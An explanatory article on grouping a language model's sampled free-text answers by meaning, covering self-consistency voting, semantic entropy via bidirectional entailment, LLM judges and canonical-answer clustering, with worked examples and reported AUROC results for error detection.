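# Clustering free-text answers by meaning with entailment, embeddings and model judgments

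## Why answers must be grouped by meaning before votes are counted

Clustering answers by meaning is a step in methods that ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give much the same answer. Repeated runs differ under sampling, which picks each token at random according to the probabilities. Here, "sampled answers" means several answers produced by sampling from one model for the same question.

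People sample multiple answers either to return a better answer than a single run would give or to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. In both cases they have to count how many samples agree, which requires a rule for when two pieces of text are the same answer.

### Counting identical strings

The simplest rule is that two answers agree when their strings are identical. Exact-match voting applies this rule and returns the most frequent string. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made the method popular under the name self-consistency. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many such replies, cut the final answer out of each with a small parser, and took a vote. With m samples and final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises

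Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. The reasoning itself drops out of the formula: two replies that reach 18 by different routes are two votes for 18. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, went from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-normalised probability for the reply gave 74.1%, so a plain count lost nothing.

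Recent models leave less room for such gains. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much accuracy improved with eight samples instead of one on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Models running in a reasoning mode started between 94.8% and 96.4% and gained 1.1 percentage points on average, while models without one started between 84.4% and 90.2% and gained 3.5. Both gains were about a quarter of the single-sample error rate.

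Voting helps because correct answers match while wrong ones tend to differ, so its success depends heavily on which answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct and identical, and a vote among nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers. Only the pattern of agreement differs between the two cases, and a faulty rule for deciding which answers agree can change that pattern just as much as the model can.

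Comparing answers as strings works almost perfectly for numbers and multiple choice, because an option letter has only one spelling and a parser can extract the final number from a page of algebra. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, explain that the parser should discard the rest of the page because correct solutions reach the same result by different steps, so comparing whole derivations would separate samples that agree. String comparison can still miss equal numbers that are written differently. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models*, give the example of 1/√3 and √3/3. Symbolic algebra software can recognise the match, but when the answers are diverse it may have to compare nearly every pair, and N answers make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Chen and colleagues report that this checking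 can take as long as generating the answers.

Free text has no such normal form. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but said it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree. Later work has mostly looked for that measure. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), a method for drawing answers from several reasoning paths, abandons string voting on open-ended questions because exact matches are rare. Some researchers change the voting rule by task. In *PoTRE* (2026), a study of test-time reasoning, the self-consistency baseline uses exact strings for exam questions and grid puzzles, but asks a second language model to find the majority view among free-form finance answers.

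### Ten answers about the capital of Australia

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, as follows.

| Answer string | Votes | Meaning | Votes for the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | Canberra | 6 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra | 6 |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | Canberra | 6 |
| Sydney | 3 | Sydney | 3 |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne | 1 |

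Of the ten samples, six correctly answer Canberra, three answer Sydney, and one gives a different answer. Exact-match voting picks Sydney because its three votes share one wording, while the Canberra votes are split across three wordings with two votes each. Grouping the answers by meaning before counting picks Canberra, with six votes.

Researchers found the same effect in model probabilities before they found it in votes. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied multiple-choice tests in which the model ranks the text of each option by its probability. Probabilities over all possible strings sum to one, so a higher probability for one synonym leaves less for the others. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher. Ranking by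 string probability therefore favours answers with few paraphrases. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem only when the model replies with a letter.

Splitting votes across wordings does not always change the winner. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it cannot when the probability on strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The same condition applies to votes. Sydney leads the most common Canberra wording by one vote, but the other Canberra wordings hold four, so grouping them makes Canberra the winner. If Sydney had taken nine of ten votes, regrouping the remaining vote could not have changed the result.

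### When a judgment of sameness yields clusters

To count meanings, a program needs equivalence judgments, which are decisions on whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. It makes these judgments one pair at a time, and they must be consistent with one another. They are consistent if sameness is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C).

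Sorting requires exactly these properties. Each answer is grouped with every answer that matches it. If the groups around A and B share a member C, then A matches C and C matches B, so A matches B and the two groups are the same. Any two groups are therefore either identical or have no members in common, so every answer belongs to exactly one group, called a semantic cluster.

A test of whether one answer implies the other is not symmetric. "Canberra, founded in 1913" implies "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not imply the date. Failures of transitivity are harder to notice. Suppose a judge matches two estimates of a river's length when they differ by at most 50 km, and the samples are 1,000, 1,040 and 1,080 km. The judge matches 1,040 with each of the others but does not match 1,000 with 1,080. A program that compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster will form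 two clusters if it starts from 1,000 and one if it starts from 1,040, so the vote depends on the order of the answers.

Exact-match voting is easy to run partly because string identity is an equivalence relation. Any rule that assigns each answer a label and then compares labels also defines an equivalence relation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using a strong language model to reduce every reply to a short standard answer. Most automatic judges compare answers in pairs, which doesn't guarantee an equivalence relation, so the clustering procedure has to form consistent groups from judgments that may conflict.

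### Cluster share and entropy

The cluster share is the fraction of sampled answers that fall in a given cluster. The Canberra cluster has a share of 0.6, while the most common string has a share of 0.3.

Entropy summarises the whole distribution in one number. For shares p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when all the answers fall together, and for ten answers that all differ it reaches ln 10, or 2.30. Over the five strings in the example the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and H = 3 × 0.322 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 1.56 nats. Over the three meanings they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and H = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 nats. The missing 0.66 nats is 0.6 × ln 3, the entropy of an even choice among three wordings, which arises in six cases out of ten. It measures variety of phrasing and has no bearing on which city the model names.

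Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, called the entropy of the distribution over meanings semantic entropy. Their example shows how string entropy can mislead. If a model gives "Paris", "Rome" and "London" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, string and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", string entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the model now puts 0.9 on Paris. Kuhn and colleagues computed semantic entropy from token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version that uses only the share of answers in each cluster. The 0.90 above is a discrete semantic entropy.

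### Tools for comparing, and tests for scores

Two kinds of software do much of the comparing. One is the natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction, or neutral. It can also report a probability for each label. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that use the entailment probability as a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no answer.

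An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that represents a text. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because it varies by degree, someone must choose how similar answers need to be to belong in the same cluster.

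One way researchers test a confidence or uncertainty score is with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and 0.691 for entropy over the wordings. This is direct evidence that grouping by meaning helps identify wrong answers, at least on the 2023-era models they tested.

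A method is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Nakkiran and colleagues apply this definition to the share of answers that have the most common meaning. A cluster share of 0.6, as for Canberra, would be calibrated if 60% of answers with that share were right. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged but makes a calibrated method badly miscalibrated.

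### Comparing answers and scoring them

Every method in this field makes two choices, which its inventors may present as one: how to compare two answers, and how to turn the comparisons into a chosen answer or a confidence score. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) describes three steps for models whose internals the user cannot access: sample responses, compute the similarity of each pair, then compute uncertainty or confidence from the similarities. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) makes the separation explicit by allowing any similarity measure in the second step and varying the third.

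In the Canberra example, the last step can be done in several ways even after the comparisons are settled, with similarity 1 for answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise. One can return a member of the largest cluster, report that cluster's share of the answers (0.6), or report the entropy of the clusters (0.90). One can also skip the clusters and score each answer by its average similarity to the other nine, which is 5/9 for a Canberra answer, 2/9 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne.

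When a method gives a wrong result, the comparison may have put votes for Canberra in different groups, or the votes may have been counted correctly but most of the samples shared a mistake. Better comparison fixes only the first problem, which is why it matters to keep the choices apart. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that extra votes can become "a confident shared error" either when it is unclear which answers are equivalent or when samples are correlated.

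There are four main approaches. Kuhn and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, treat two answers as equivalent when each entails the other, and cluster answers on that basis. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, show all the samples to a language model and ask it for the most consistent one, so a single call handles both comparison and scoring. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, group answers whose embeddings lie close together and return the one nearest the centre of the dominant group. Bhattacharjya and colleagues compute confidence from the degrees of similarity between answers, without deciding which answers are the same.

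## Two answers match if each entails the other

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences mean the same thing if a reader could infer each from the other, so Kuhn and colleagues use bidirectional entailment, which counts two answers as equivalent when each entails the other.

### The case for mutual implication

Entailment is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. Requiring it in both directions makes the relation symmetric, so mutual entailment is an equivalence relation, as clustering requires.

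The test depends on what the answers assert, not how much wording they share. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" differ by one word, but neither entails the other. "France's capital is Paris" has a different structure from the first sentence, but each entails the other. The test also needs little setup. An NLI model returns one of three labels, so users don't have to choose a similarity threshold, as they would with embeddings. They also don't have to collect examples of right and wrong answers for each new task.

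Many answers are not full statements. "Paris" alone asserts nothing, so it cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does entail it as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question before both answers when comparing them, which tests whether the two mean the same thing as replies to that question. Context can also separate answers that would pass for synonyms elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues found that their system had wrongly merged "brain" with "central nervous system" when the question was what encephalitis inflames.

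### The algorithm step by step

Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, an NLI model much smaller than the language models that generate the answers. Their algorithm processes the sampled answers one at a time.

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and the first member of an existing cluster. Put the question in front of each.
3. Ask the NLI model whether the old answer entails the new one, then whether the new one entails the old.
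4. If both labels are "entailment", add the new answer to that cluster. If not, repeat the comparison with the next cluster.
5. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this answer.
6. Continue from step 2 until no answers are left.

Comparing a new answer with one member of each cluster is enough. Mutual entailment is transitive, so an answer that matches one member matches all the others. An NLI model makes mistakes, so its judgments are only approximately transitive, and the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

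The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers agree. If ten answers all differ, the second needs one comparison, the third two, and so on up to nine for the last, which makes 45 pairs. Each pair needs two calls to the NLI model, so the maximum is 90 calls. If all ten agree, nine pairs and 18 calls are enough. The ten answers about Australia need 12 pairs and 24 calls if the first Canberra answer comes before the first Sydney answer and Melbourne comes last. The other five Canberra answers and the first Sydney answer take one comparison each, and the other two Sydney answers and Melbourne take two each.

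Kuhn and colleagues note that each comparison takes less time than the main model needs to produce a single token, so sampling the answers takes most of the computation. Comparisons take a larger share if a large language model judges entailment, as GPT-3.5 did in most of the later experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. They estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

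### From clusters to entropy

Each cluster now needs a probability. A language model gives an answer s, made of tokens s₁, s₂, …, the product of its token probabilities given the question x:

P(s | x) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x).

The probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the answers that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every s in c.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

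SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over every meaning c.

In the earlier Paris example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other as replies to the question, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for "London". Semantic entropy is then 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 nats, compared with 0.94 nats when each string is counted separately.

Nobody can list every string that a model might produce, so in practice the sums cover only the sampled answers. The 2023 and 2024 papers then estimate the entropy differently. For K clusters C₁, …, C_K, Kuhn and colleagues use

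SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σₖ ln P(Cₖ | x).

They describe this as an unbiased estimate. An average over the sampled answers would be unbiased if the cluster probabilities were exact, because each meaning would count in proportion to how often the model produces it. The published formula averages over clusters instead, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For Paris and London it gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20 nats, almost four times the true value.

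Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability:

SE(x) ≈ −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ = P(Cₖ | x) / Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | x).

They say that the old and new estimators should have the same expected value, but that the new one gave much better results.

They divide by the total because they adjust for answer length. A long answer has a low probability simply because its probability is the product of many numbers below one. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer has probability 0.81 and a 20-token answer 0.12. To remove this effect, Farquhar and colleagues replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. These means can add up to more than one. If the two answers share a cluster, its total is 1.8. With a second cluster at 0.6, the entropy formula would give −1.06 + 0.31 = −0.75 nats, and an entropy cannot be negative. Dividing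 each cluster's total by the overall total of 2.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.56 nats. Both papers say that this length adjustment has little theoretical justification. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, it made a large difference on a dataset with answers of varied length and none on one with uniformly short answers.

For discrete semantic entropy, qₖ is the fraction of sampled answers in cluster k. Nine Paris answers and one London answer again give 0.33 nats. With ten samples, these fractions can only be multiples of 0.1, but with more samples they approach the model's probability of producing each meaning.

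### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a passage it is given. The largest model gave ten sampled answers to each question, which the researchers used to compute the entropy, and a separate main answer, which they marked by its overlap with a reference answer. It got 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions right.

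Semantic entropy predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-adjusted entropy over strings scored 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning helped modestly. As the theory predicts, the model gave more distinct meanings when its main answer was wrong. On TriviaQA it gave an average of 3.89 when wrong and 1.89 when right, and on CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Counting the clusters gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to the full method, but only 0.66 on CoQA, where the clusters' probabilities mattered more.

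The results also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At low temperatures the answers are accurate but hardly vary, and raising the temperature adds variety but lowers their quality. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best results on both datasets. At high temperatures on CoQA, string entropy performed better than semantic entropy. Many of the answers there were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, which the NLI model could not sort reliably.

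Farquhar and colleagues tested the method more broadly but claimed only that it detects confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D. They do not expect the method to catch an error that a model repeats every time.

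They tested LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The researchers asked for full sentences and withheld all supporting passages, because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they computed entropy from ten answers at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 mark a separate low-temperature answer against the reference.

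Across these 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, and string entropy had 0.691. Two other methods scored about the same as string entropy. P(True), which shows a model its own sampled answers and takes the probability the model assigns to one of them being true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well.

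Grouping by meaning therefore added about 0.10 to the AUROC in 2024, compared with 0.03 or less in 2023. Longer answers are a likely reason, because a full sentence can be reworded in far more ways than a two-word reply. But Farquhar and colleagues had also changed the estimator, the entailment judge and how answers were marked, and had fixed software bugs that lowered the earlier scores, so the two experiments do not show how much each of these contributed.

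### Checking a biography claim by claim

Mutual entailment suits answers that make a single claim. A biography makes many, so two biographies of the same person will rarely entail each other. Resampling the text one sentence at a time does not solve this, because one sample may describe the person's family where another describes their profession. This difference would look like uncertainty about the facts, even though only their order varied.

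Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by turning each claim back into questions. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false. They then scored each claim as follows.

1. A language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
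2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, with the biography up to that point in view but not the claim itself.
3. A program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
4. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's score.

For 150 claims, this requires 900 questions and 2,700 new answers. Each entropy is calculated over four items, the claim and three new answers. It ranges from 0, when the new answers all agree with the claim, to ln 4 (1.39 nats), when all four items differ. The program assigns the maximum if more than half of the answers amount to a refusal, such as "unknown".

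For this task the researchers went back to using DeBERTa to judge entailment. Because DeBERTa misses some true matches, they loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" then matches "1 October 1998", which strict mutual entailment would keep separate. However, matching is no longer guaranteed to be transitive. For example, "Germany" matches both "Ulm, Germany" and "Berlin, Germany", although those two contradict each other.

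Discrete semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than an adapted version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the claims each method rated least reliable were discarded, the remaining claims were also more accurate with discrete semantic entropy, until about 20% had been discarded. After that, P(True) did slightly better. There were only 45 false claims, so such small differences mean little. Farquhar and colleagues attribute most of the method's errors to the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

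### Results on newer models

OPT, LLaMA 2 and Falcon are now outdated, and results on later models are more mixed. In *SeSE*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used semantic entropy as a baseline for their own method and tested it on the same five kinds of question as the 2024 paper. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested semantic entropy with a very small model on eight datasets. Both papers also measured length-adjusted string entropy, so the benefit of grouping by meaning can be compared with the earlier results.

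| Models | Datasets | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, string entropy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | Kuhn and colleagues |
| OPT-30B | CoQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | Kuhn and colleagues |
| LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral | Average of five | 0.79 | 0.69 | Farquhar and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of five | 0.63 | 0.63 | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Average of five | 0.78 | 0.72 | Peng and colleagues |
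| Qwen3-4B | Average of five | 0.76 | 0.76 | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B | Average of five | 0.75 | 0.70 | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Average of eight | 0.62 | 0.61 | *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* |

Among the newer models, grouping by meaning clearly helps only the two largest. This fits Kuhn and colleagues' finding that the advantage grew with model size. Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On SVAMP, semantic entropy scored 0.83 for Llama-3.1-70B but 0.55, barely above chance, for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.2-1B, it beat string entropy on six datasets, mostly by small margins, but scored 0.60 on BioASQ, where string entropy scored 0.69.

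Part of the problem may be that a strict test treats all mismatches alike. Peng and colleagues asked two models where Albert Einstein was born. One gave the answers "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" and "Germany", all of which are true. The other gave "Ulm, Germany", "Bern, Switzerland" and "Vienna, Austria". Both sets form three clusters of similar size, so their semantic entropies are nearly equal (0.96 and 0.93 nats), although only the second model contradicted itself.

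Scores can differ widely even for one model on one dataset. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, higher than any in the original papers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of small models compressed to run on a user's device, reports 0.691 for the same model and dataset. But the model got only 12 of 200 questions right in the audit, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.50 to 0.86. A simple measure of word overlap between the samples scored 0.836 in the same audit, which is statistically a tie. Word overlap should do best on short trivia answers, since two correct replies will usually share the key name.

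Results also depend on the model. Phillips and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.844 for Qwen3-4B, 0.823 for Ministral-8B and 0.752 for Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-4B, many questions had an entropy of zero whether the answer was right or wrong. A classifier using the model's internal state did better, at 0.888. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 error-detection methods, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets and found that performance depended on both the task and the model.

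The zeros in semantic entropy appear to result from training models to follow instructions and human preferences. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0% of questions before this training and 28.5% after it. When all ten answers fall in one cluster, semantic entropy is zero, so it cannot rank these questions against each other. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, clustering by bidirectional entailment gave an AUROC of 0.51, and changing the size of the NLI model made no difference.

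Not all models lose this variety. Liu found single-meaning rates of 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, whose developers used a different training recipe. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test for the method, because models produce many popular misconceptions with high confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on it. On more ordinary questions, recent results are closer to the original ones. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, obtained 0.77 to 0.84 with fine-tuned versions of two small Gemma 4 models. However, they pooled several versions of each model, so their score also reflects disagreement between versions.

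The approach has continued to work well on long text. Peng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both much stronger than the GPT-4 used in the biography experiment, write passages without search or other tools. They split the passages into 7,407 claims, about a quarter of which were false, and used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment. Discrete semantic entropy scored 0.78 and 0.79 on the two sets of DeepSeek claims, and 0.83 and 0.85 on the two Gemini sets. P(True) scored between 0.72 and 0.79, and the models' stated confidence scored lower still.

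## Asking a language model which answers agree

An NLI model applies a fixed test learned from labelled examples. A general-purpose language model can also compare answers, and its user can say in the prompt what counts as the same. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

### What a general model adds

Judging whether two answers match often requires factual knowledge. Matching "5 km" with "5,000 metres" requires converting units, and matching "Paris" with "the capital of France" requires knowing the capital. A large general model has learned far more of these aliases and conversions than a small NLI model. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds and found that DeBERTa, an NLI model, missed slightly more true matches than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports that DeBERTa's mistakes occasionally caused the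 2024 paper's code to put even identical strings in different clusters.

A judge can also use the question to interpret a fragment. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o group answers to the question of which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The model put "Concave lens" and "Concave" together and kept "Convex" apart, although "Concave" looks more like "Convex" than like "Concave lens".

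The strongest reason to use a judge may be that it takes instructions. Xia and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore differences in wording, length, filler, and words that strengthen or weaken a claim. Under this rule, "Jupiter" matches "I think it's Jupiter", but "Mars" does not match "Maybe Venus". A strict entailment test could separate the first pair, because thinking something is true does not imply that it is. The looser rule makes sense for counting votes, since both replies name the same planet. But it discards the doubt the model expressed, so anyone who wants to use that doubt has to measure it separately.

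A smaller judge is sometimes the better choice. Farquhar and colleagues chose DeBERTa for the biography claims because it gave a higher AUROC on their training examples than the alternatives. This result did not surprise them because the claims and the new answers were short.

### Four ways to put the question

The most direct approach keeps the entailment test and changes only the model that applies it. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, asked whether the first semantically entails the second, and allowed three replies: entailment, contradiction or neutral. Ten answers still require at most 90 calls, and a program can avoid some of them by skipping the second direction whenever the first fails.

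Asking whether two answers mean the same thing covers both directions in one call, which halves the maximum number of calls to 45. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for marking answers, which gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked for a yes or no. Xia and colleagues marked answers in a similar way, with six short worked examples in the prompt. Either prompt would also work on two sampled answers.

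A third design labels each reply separately instead of comparing replies with each other. Nakkiran and colleagues send each reply to a strong language model and ask it to extract a canonical short answer, such as a single word. Replies with the same short answer belong to the same cluster, so ten replies take ten calls. They write this step as a function B that takes a question and a reply and returns a class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, as in semantic entropy, but B replaces the entailment test. They also apply B to the reference answer, so the same function forms the clusters and identifies the correct one. The method works on replies of very different lengths, and they used it on single words, full sentences and long chains of reasoning.

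The design that needs the fewest calls shows the judge the question and all the answers at once, in a single call. Xia and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and all ten answers, and asked it to return the answers in groups, with a number for each answer. Universal Self-Consistency also puts the whole list in one prompt, but it asks only for the most consistent answer. With a list of groups, a program can also calculate each cluster's share of the answers and the entropy.

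| Design | Most calls for ten answers | Most calls for N answers | Times the judge reads each answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 90 | N(N − 1) | 18 |
| Yes-or-no equivalence | 45 | N(N − 1)/2 | 9 |
| Canonical short answers | 10 | N | 1 |
| Grouping the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap widens quickly with more samples. Clustering 40 answers, the number sampled per question for the PaLM results on GSM8K, could take 1,560 entailment calls or 780 equivalence calls, but converting each answer to a canonical form would take only 40.

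Removing duplicate strings first reduces the work in every design. The ten answers about Australia contain five distinct strings. If the three Canberra wordings come first, the greedy algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues makes five comparisons instead of 12, which takes ten entailment calls or five equivalence calls. Producing canonical answers also takes five calls. Removing duplicates also prevents the error that Ciosek and colleagues found, since the judge never receives identical strings as separate items.

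When new samples arrive later, a design that gives each answer a canonical form needs one more call per new answer, and the existing labels stay the same. Pairwise designs compare each new answer with the existing clusters until one matches. A whole-list judge has to group the longer list again and may group the earlier answers differently.

### Which designs always give consistent groups

A model's yes-or-no verdicts on pairs of answers can contradict one another. Three answers form three pairs, so the verdicts can come out in eight ways, five of which correspond to a way of grouping the answers. The other three violate transitivity because one answer matches both of the others, but those two don't match each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which gives 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) combinations of verdicts but only 115,975 ways to group the answers.

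Even a competent judge can produce conflicting verdicts, because one mistake is enough. If ten answers all mean the same and the judge independently gets 2% of pairs wrong, the chance that all 45 verdicts are right is 0.98⁴⁵, or 40%. The greedy algorithm would rarely run into this problem, because it would stop after nine comparisons if they all found a match. It also places each answer in exactly one cluster whatever the verdicts, but its result depends on the order of the answers.

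A program that does collect all 45 verdicts needs a rule for settling conflicts. If it joins any answers connected by a chain of matches, one wrong "yes" can merge two large clusters. Requiring every pair in a cluster to match prevents this, but then one wrong "no" breaks a cluster up.

Canonical answers cannot conflict in this way because each reply has one label, and the program keeps that label even if the judge would give a different one on a second attempt. Whole-list grouping also avoids these conflicts as long as every answer appears in exactly one group. A language model can leave an answer out or list it twice, but the program can easily detect this from the numbering and repeat the call.

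Consistent groups can still be wrong because the judge writes each canonical answer without seeing the others. It may reduce one reply to "USA" and another to "United States", which string matching then counts as votes for different answers. Asking for a fixed format helps with dates and numbers, but names are harder to standardise. A judge given the whole list can compare both forms and group them together.

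### How well judges agree with people

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its entailment labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good error detection. They also checked by hand several methods for marking answers against a reference, and GPT-4 gave the best results.

Xia and colleagues tested newer judges on 200 examples, 50 from each of four question-answering datasets. Two models and two people, one with a background in AI and one without, used the same prompt to judge whether a model's answer meant the same as the reference answer.

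| Judges compared | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 93.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o and the first person | 93.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o and the second person | 90.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 and the first person | 93.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 and the second person | 91.0% | 0.78 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by luck. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

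κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply a pₑ of about 0.57 for the two people, so much of their 93% agreement would be expected by chance.

The two people disagreed on 7% of the examples. On those, any judge can agree with only one of them, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 96.5%. GPT-4o averaged 91.5%. Where the two people agreed with each other, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 94.6% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so only slightly more often, at 95.2%.

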